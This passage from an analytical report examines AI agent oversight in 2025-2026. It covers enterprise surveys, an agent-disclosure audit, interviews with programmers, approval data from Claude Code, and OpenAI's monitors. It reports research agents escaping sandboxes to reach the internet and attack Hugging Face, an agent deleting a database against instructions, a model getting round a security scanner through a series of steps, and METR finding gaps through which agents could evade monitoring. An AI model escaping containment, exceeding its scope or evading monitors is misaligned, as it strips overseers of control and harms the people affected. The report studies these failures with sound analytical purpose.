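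The second pause followed another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Condon writes that OpenAI decided to stop training hours after the 25 September disclosure about government websites. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as resuming on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so it began on 20 September. The new escape was therefore probably the immediate cause, and the older incidents on government sites added to the pressure.

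OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes, some of which let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before resuming. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. A separate review by METR and Redwood Research, published on 22 October, had found a weakness in that monitoring, which OpenAI said it had since repaired.

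The agents that production teams kept in sandboxes in 2025 were much less capable than OpenAI's research models, so those sandboxes may have been enough to make them safe. But the same sandbox may not contain a more persistent model, so a company that upgrades its model should test its restrictions again.

In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This is the clearest case in this section of out-of-scope behaviour stopping the release of a model meant for the public, but the account comes from the press, and OpenAI may have had other reasons as well.

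The delay doesn't seem to have lasted long. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between the two pauses, and Epoch AI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of the year. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* reported that by mid-October ChatGPT's agents had greater access to personal information and more opportunities to work with less direct supervision, and gave a new feature called Dots as an example.

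So OpenAI was restricting agents in its laboratory while giving them more freedom in its products. These policies can be consistent if the released models were safer and better monitored than the research ones. They also suggest that OpenAI saw the problem as a reason to delay particular models rather than scale back its work on agents. These events happened in the second half of 2026, so they can't explain the slow spread of agents in 2025.

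### How often agents act out of scope

The Replit and Hugging Face cases prove that such failures are possible and show what the companies did next, but researchers can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many similar tasks agents completed without incident. The cases are also unrepresentative, because journalists report the dramatic ones and many companies have no reason to publish their own. METR's count of 700 agents out of 1,200 describes one large incident rather than 1,200 independent trials, because the agents shared a message board and influenced one another, so it isn't a 58% failure rate.

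The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 technology and security leaders about their agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that 29% of organisations had experienced a measurable impact, and another 35.6% had caught a near-miss before it caused material harm.

The last two figures add up to 64.6%, so the 65% probably combines them. If so, more than half of the organisations in the 65% had stopped the agent before it did material harm. An agent that tried to open a forbidden folder and failed might then count the same as one that deleted a customer database. Even "measurable impact" could mean anything from an afternoon of extra work to a large financial loss.

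The 65% is also a share of organisations, not of agents or actions. If a company's agents take a million actions a year, and each action independently has about a one in 950,000 chance of being out of scope, the company has a 65% chance of at least one incident. With only 10,000 actions, a rate of about one in 9,500 gives the same result. The 65% figure is therefore consistent with two rates that differ by a factor of a hundred. Companies that use agents more are also more likely to report an incident, even if their agents are no worse.

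The respondents were probably heavier users than most. At 46% of their organisations, agents were scaling across several departments and production workflows. A few months earlier, McKinsey had found a smaller share even among large organisations, though it counted any that were scaling agents in at least one function.

EMA carried out the survey for Cequence Security, which sells security software and benefits if companies worry about their agents. The answers may still be accurate, but a sponsor can influence the questions and the choice of headline. An equally accurate but less alarming headline would have been "Agents caused a measurable impact at 29% of companies."

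Other surveys produced different figures because their questions differed. Avanade's 46% covered security, privacy and compliance problems with several kinds of AI, whether or not an agent had exceeded its authority. VentureBeat's 61% covered agents and other AI features that passed their tests and then failed in front of customers. An agent that gives a wrong answer within its authority would count in VentureBeat's figure but not in EMA's. Averaging these results or treating a difference between them as a trend would be a mistake.

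EMA's figure could also be too low, because companies can't report incidents they never noticed. According to Mascellino, 47% of respondents had no reliable inventory of their agents, and just over 46% couldn't easily produce a full record of what one agent had done in the previous 30 days. Only seven organisations said they usually first learned of out-of-scope actions from a customer or partner, but the wallet case shows that after some failures there is nobody to complain.

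Respondents were also more confident than their practices justified. While 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7% gave agents the minimum access necessary. So at least 61% were confident without limiting access this way. When an agent exceeded its scope, 54.5% needed hours and manual work to contain it.

The surveyed companies had paused indefinitely or formally ended 30% of their agent pilots, and security was a major factor in 48.5% of these cases. These figures imply that security helped to stop about 15% of all pilots. This is some of the most direct evidence that security concerns led companies to give up on agents, although respondents could presumably name other major factors too, and the pilots had not yet become working deployments.

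Many stalled agent projects left behind credentials and access to live systems, according to EMA. Someone who stole those credentials could use them as the intruders used Drift's tokens, even after the company had stopped using the agent.

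## Whether agents' actions can be seen and stopped: audits and field studies

The makers of most leading agents in 2025 documented a way to stop them, but companies often couldn't tell from their logs whether an agent or an employee had acted. Programmers rarely watched their agents work and mostly checked the results afterwards, taking shortcuts when they did. Weak oversight seems to have limited how much work careful users handed over at once, but employees elsewhere still set up agents without their security departments' knowledge.

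### What developers disclosed about 30 agents

The AI Agent Index is an audit of 30 agents on sale in 2025. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each product, mainly in public documents, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025. Eight of the 45 concern safety, testing and social impact, which makes 240 entries across the 30 products. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%).

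Products for businesses had the largest share of safety entries missing, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight points, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information on one.

| What the researchers looked for | What they found among the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Records of what the agent did | 10 gave detailed records of actions with visible reasoning; 6 gave only summarised reasoning |
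| Usage monitoring | 12 offered none, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit |
| Stop controls | 20 documented a way to pause or stop the agent; 4 that could run by themselves documented none |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI | 21 had no documented default |
| Identification to websites | 7 published stable identifiers; 6 presented themselves as ordinary browser traffic |

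A product may have a safeguard that its entry doesn't list. Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" when they found no public information and reserved "none" for a confirmed absence. A company might explain its monitoring only to paying customers, for example. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products. They also didn't test the products, so a documented stop button might work badly.

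The row on usage monitoring mentions usage limits, so it probably concerns how much someone has used an agent rather than what the agent did. An agent could keep a full record of its actions and still be one of the 12.

Even a working stop button can be of little help if it can't stop one agent without stopping the others, and it doesn't reverse what an agent has already done. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A company with one agent sending wrong invoices and nine answering customers would have to halt all ten, so a manager might hesitate while the invoices kept going out. Users of Perplexity's Comet had little opportunity to step in once it had started a task.

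Many companies gave their agents less autonomy than the available products allowed. In the Index, browser agents ran at L4 or L5, where the user only approves or observes, and business agents often ran at L3 to L5 once set up. Most of the production teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in the same year gave their agents much less freedom. The people deploying agents were therefore limiting them at least partly by choice.

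Developers disclosed little evidence about the safety of their agents. The AI Agent Index website lists 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, and developers had disclosed safety tests of the agent itself for only four of them. Testing the underlying model isn't enough, because the damage a mistake can do depends on the agent's tools and permissions. Data security certificates were more common, and only five of the 30 products had no documented compliance standard. But these certificates cover how the seller protects data, so a buyer still wouldn't know from them whether it could stop an agent from making a payment.

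### Agents that act in an employee's name

Suppose the manufacturer's manager sets up her agent with her own login. On Tuesday, someone changes a customer's bank details in the database, and a payment leaves an hour later. Both logs show the manager's name. She may have made the change herself, or the agent may have made it by mistake or because of a planted instruction. An investigator would have to match the times in the platforms' logs against the agent's own record of its actions, if it kept one. If the manager was working in the database that morning, the times might not show which of them made the change.

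This arrangement is common. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* describes data that the security company Nudge Security collected from its customers' systems in 2026. Some platforms give an agent its own account, but agents often use the access of the employee who created them, or a connection that a whole team shares. With a shared connection, the log may not even link an action to one person.

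Among customers with at least one agent, the median organisation had seven, and more than half had agents on two or more platforms. Each platform has its own administration page and permission rules. The agents run inside these platforms, so software that monitors company laptops doesn't detect them. An agent without its own account also adds no new entry to the system that manages employees' logins.

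An agent's access can also outlast the reason for it. If the manager moves to another department, the company may change her permissions but leave the agent's connections unchanged. Permissions that employees grant to AI tools last until someone revokes them, often long after the employees have stopped using the tools. The intruders who stole Drift's tokens in 2025 exploited standing permissions of this kind.

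Nudge Security's figures come from records of connections, so they are better evidence than managers' estimates. But its customers have bought a product for finding such connections, so they may differ from other companies, and Nudge Security gains if readers worry about hidden agents. The data also measure access rather than harm, and an agent that uses an employee's login to summarise meetings may never cause a problem.

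A survey by ServiceNow, which sells software for managing agents, suggests that many companies could detect unusual agent behaviour but not stop it automatically. NDTV Profit reports that 51% of 500 security leaders in India had automatic real-time detection of such behaviour, but 67% had no way to intervene automatically. At least 18% therefore had automatic detection without automatic intervention. A person could still respond, but a bank transfer, for example, may be complete before anyone reads the alert.

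In the same survey, 37% of respondents had found agents in live use during the previous year that nobody had registered with the security team. Only 18% had a single screen showing all their agents. ServiceNow also reported that 92% had experienced a security incident related to an agent, but the press account doesn't define an incident, so the figure could include trivial ones. The 37% figure is more useful here because it describes growth that weak oversight failed to prevent, since security teams can't reject agents they don't know about.

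### Agent identities and signed requests

The obvious remedy is to give each agent its own identity. The database would then record that the manager's agent had changed the bank details on her behalf, which is the true delegation that South recommended. The company could also cancel the agent's access without locking the manager out of her account. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* recommends that every agent have a named owner, limited permissions and credentials that the company can revoke quickly. It also reports that the US standards agency NIST started an initiative on agent security and identity in February 2026, though the standards will be voluntary and much of the work is unfinished.

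Agents are harder to identify when they visit websites that their users' companies don't control. Browsers and other programs usually send a short label with each request that identifies them. Any program can copy the label, so a website can also check whether the request came from an internet address that the developer has published. Seven of the 30 agents in the Index allowed both the label check and the address check.

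Signed requests are harder to fake. ChatGPT agent signs each request with a private key held by OpenAI, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key, which OpenAI publishes. An impostor can copy the label but can't produce a valid signature without the private key. ChatGPT agent was the only product in the Index that signed its requests.

A signature leaves much of the manufacturer's problem unsolved because it proves which product sent a request, but not that the user wanted it. If a planted instruction led the agent to make a fraudulent payment, the request would still carry a valid signature. The signature also wouldn't connect the payment to the email that prompted it. That would require a record covering all the platforms.

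Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid identification, since a shop that recognises an agent can block it, as Amazon did with Meta's Muse. Some even advertise ways to avoid detection, such as Browser Use, which says its agent can get past systems that block automated visitors and browse "like a human". Better identification could therefore reduce the number of sites where agents work, at least until shops and developers agree on terms. But banks and payment services may never admit agents they can't recognise, so in the long run agents may need to identify themselves to do the most valuable work.

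### How programmers supervised agents in 2025

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 programmers in July and August 2025 about how they kept control of their agents. Nearly all used agents several times a week at work. Twelve worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most had generous budgets, so the results describe well-equipped enthusiasts.

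Programmers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed files the agent must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. They also split large tasks into small ones they could test separately. One programmer learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one.

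Hardly any of the programmers watched the agent while it worked. Some skimmed its account of what it was doing, or noticed a problem only because the agent was taking unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too small to need more attention. Watching also helped little when programmers couldn't correct the agent. One reported having to stop it, rewrite the request and start again because redirecting it didn't work.

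Programmers therefore did most of their supervision at the end, when they reviewed the finished code. This was slow because they hadn't written the code themselves. One took a long time to work out how to change a font size. When they asked the agent to fix a mistake, it might also alter other parts of the program, so they had to read everything again. If a review takes 20 minutes and the agent needs three attempts, the programmer spends an hour reading, which may be longer than writing the code would have taken.

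To save time, the programmers relied on four shortcuts:

- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the work.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed summaries and changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

Each shortcut works most of the time and fails in a predictable way. Replit's agent deleted a database despite clear instructions not to change anything, so agreeing on a plan guarantees little. Tests find only the mistakes someone thought to test for. One programmer was more confident when two agents gave similar answers, but agents can also agree because they misread the request in the same way. Another released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

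The programmers checked agents' work more closely when the stakes were higher. Some let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while one read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. This is sensible, but it means agents saved the least time on the most important work.

These interviews are some of the best evidence that oversight limited agents in 2025, because they took place that year and concern the profession where agents were most successful. The programmers used agents but gave them small tasks, partly because they could check small tasks, and some wondered at what point so much guidance would cancel out the benefit. A faster way to confirm that the code was right would probably have changed how they used agents, but better monitoring screens alone might not have, since many chose not to look at the records they already had.

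### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Interviews can't show how often people approve or stop an agent. The largest set of figures on this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's models through its API.

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, citing Anthropic's data, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while people with around 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests.

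The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that people were approving requests without reading them. A perfectly careful user would also approve 93% of requests if that share were harmless. To tell careful approval from reflex, researchers would need to know how often people approved actions they should have rejected, and how often they rejected actions they should have approved.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study. The most favourable reading is that people learn to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, which would be a better use of their attention than approving hundreds of harmless steps.

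Interruptions could also have risen for reasons other than greater alertness. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, but someone who has turned on automatic approval can only interrupt, so interruptions would rise as more people turned it on, even if they were no more alert. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Those who found the agent frustrating may have given up before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the sample. Users may also interrupt to add something they just remembered, rather than to correct the agent.

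Anthropic also concludes from its data that existing models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, according to jc-aiwiki. The growth was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. If Anthropic is right, users' trust and habits limited what agents did, not just the models' abilities. But Anthropic sells the product, and a model that can work for longer may still make mistakes that the user would rather catch early. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most people were still checking in often.

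Software can approve an agent's actions in place of a person. Claude Code's newer auto mode does this, and Willison thinks it is better than expecting people to click "OK" every few steps. He also pointed out that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases. An automatic check doesn't get tired, but a company that relies on one needs to know how often it fails in the company's own work, just as it would for a human reviewer.

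### Whether supervision wears people down

Experience may make people worse at supervising agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervision gradually erodes the skills it requires. An agent produces plans, tool requests and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and it asks for approval so often that people stop paying attention. They also no longer do the work themselves. When a serious and unusual error occurs, they are out of practice and have lost track of what the agent is doing.

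In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add a danger specific to AI, which arises if developers train agents on users' approvals. Because tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, an agent could learn to write confident summaries that discourage a closer look, even if nobody intended it.

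*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no new measurements. Some of its evidence comes from studies of other activities, including one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Its evidence about programmers comes partly from the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Samir Passi worked on both papers, so they are not independent. The argument about attention seems strong, because people in many jobs struggle to stay attentive while watching a system that rarely fails. The claim that agents cause a lasting loss of skill needs support from studies that follow the same workers for months or years, with and without agents.

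The main objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, whereas an agent acts as part of a plan already under way. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users gives the objection some support, but it can't show whether those users caught more of the serious mistakes.

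Mitchell and colleagues recommend grouping related actions so that a person can review them together, and asking reviewers to write down their own judgement before they see the agent's. They also want companies to schedule breaks, rotate staff, and have people do the work regularly without AI. Most of these measures take time. If the manufacturer's clerk has to process every fifth invoice by hand to stay in practice, the agent can take over at most 80% of them. A company that ignores the time needed to keep its reviewers competent will overestimate what an agent saves.

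### How much human review catches

Human reviewers miss some of an agent's mistakes, though companies often treat a person's approval as final. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 invoices and gets 10%, or 100, wrong. If a person reviews every invoice and catches 70% of the mistakes, 30 wrong invoices still get through, which is 3% of the total.

Reviewing every run is expensive, so the company may review only half. If it picks them at random, 65 wrong invoices get through, compared with 44 if it can pick the half that contains 80% of the mistakes. The value of review depends on how well the company chooses what to review and how good the reviewers are.

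Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, built a method for making that choice. The company first sets the reliability it needs. The agent does the work and states its confidence, and any result below a certain confidence goes to a person. If $c$ is the share of results accepted without review, $a$ is how often those are right, and $a_h$ is how often a reviewed case ends up right, the reliability of the agent and reviewers together is

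$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

The researchers, who work at the AI data company Scale AI, tried this on 750 audits of patients' medical records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They used half the cases to find the cheapest confidence threshold for each of 16 systems, then tested the thresholds on the other half. A system passed if the researchers could be 95% confident that its results, including those sent for review, were right at least 76% of the time.

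Without human review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its cases, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5, a difference of 96 cases per 1,000 audits. This was because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence identified wrong answers, so a buyer who chose by test score alone could end up paying for far more review.

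In the most extreme case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, which left no usable threshold, so it could pass only if people reviewed every case. By contrast, GLM-5.2 seemed to meet the target with people reviewing just 10.9% of cases, but the margin was too small for the researchers to be confident that it would meet it again.

Review also left many mistakes in place. Sonnet 5's estimated reliability with review was 85.6%, so about 144 of every 1,000 audits would still be wrong. By my calculation, roughly 30 of those would be cases that a reviewer got wrong. The other 114 or so would be confident answers that nobody checked, so more careful reviewers would not fix them.

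Chatrath and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that reviewed cases end up right 90% of the time, so no system in their test could do better than 90% overall. With the target raised to 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of its cases. At that point, the agent is closer to an assistant that prepares drafts. Reviewers might do worse than 90% on cases that are hard for an agent, since those may be hard for people too. Sonnet 5 would still have passed the 76% test with reviewers who were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna would have needed reviewers who were right 89% of the time.

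Mitchell and colleagues suggest several methods a company could use to measure its own reviewers, including planting known errors in the agent's work. If the manufacturer planted 100 wrong invoices and its clerk caught 70, the clerk's true detection rate would probably be between about 60% and 78%. The planted errors would have to be as subtle as real ones, and the company would have to remove any that the clerk missed before the bank paid them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results against staff.

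None of the surveys or interviews in this report gives the share of deployed agents' mistakes that human checks catch. Pan and colleagues found that many teams relied on such checks in 2025, but few teams could have said what share of mistakes their checks caught. Until they knew, they had good reason to limit what their agents could do.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

AI developers can't rely on people to read everything their agents do, so they use other models as monitors. In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that reviewed its internal coding agents after each session and passed suspicious cases to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Because this kind of review happens after the session, it can find problems but can't stop them.

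OpenAI also found that checking each action separately wasn't enough. One of its models got around a security scanner through a series of steps, and OpenAI noted that each step could look acceptable by itself even though nobody would have approved the result. The manufacturer's approvals have the same weakness. A manager might reasonably approve an update to a customer's record and, an hour later, a payment to that customer, and notice the fraud only if she saw them together. OpenAI paused its internal use of the model and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

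NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a larger system that OpenAI had by late October. Simple detectors first look for warning signs in the model's internal activity. A second model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and a third can investigate the full history of anything suspicious. People decide what to do about serious cases. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity the detectors don't flag for further review. If an agent's misbehaviour left 20 separate traces that the detectors missed, the random sample would have about a 64% chance of including at least one. Reinforcement learning runs for OpenAI's most advanced models skip the first stage because of the detectors' sensitivity, as do its internal coding agents. The second model reads their activity directly.

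The system would have identified OpenAI's agents much faster than OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, which took nine days. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the records, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That test is easier than it sounds, because OpenAI designed the system after studying this attack. The escape in September is better evidence. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later.

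Eighteen minutes is quick enough to interrupt a long attack but not a payment, which takes seconds. The monitor would have to check hard-to-reverse actions before the agent takes them, which slows the agent down. OpenAI's guidelines for training, published in September, recommend that alerts automatically pause a run before it does harm, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also call for records that agents can't alter afterwards, but they cover only one stage of training, not the agents that customers use.

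CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reported on 22 October that METR had tested the system and estimated that between 75% and 94% of the relevant agent activity was eligible for monitoring. Even if the monitors caught 90% of the misbehaviour in that activity, they would catch only about 68% to 85% of all misbehaviour, assuming that agents misbehaved equally often in the unmonitored part. Agents that could choose where to act might misbehave more where they weren't monitored, and METR found ways in which they could in principle have avoided monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR hadn't checked the fixes.

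Most companies that use agents are in a weaker position than OpenAI. They can't examine the internal activity of a model they rent, and few could afford monitoring that needs about a fifth as much computing as the agents themselves. They have to trust the developer's account of its safeguards or find an outsider who has checked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the arrangement is voluntary and the companies still largely control what the evaluators see. Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with significant commercial ties to an AI company should do this work.
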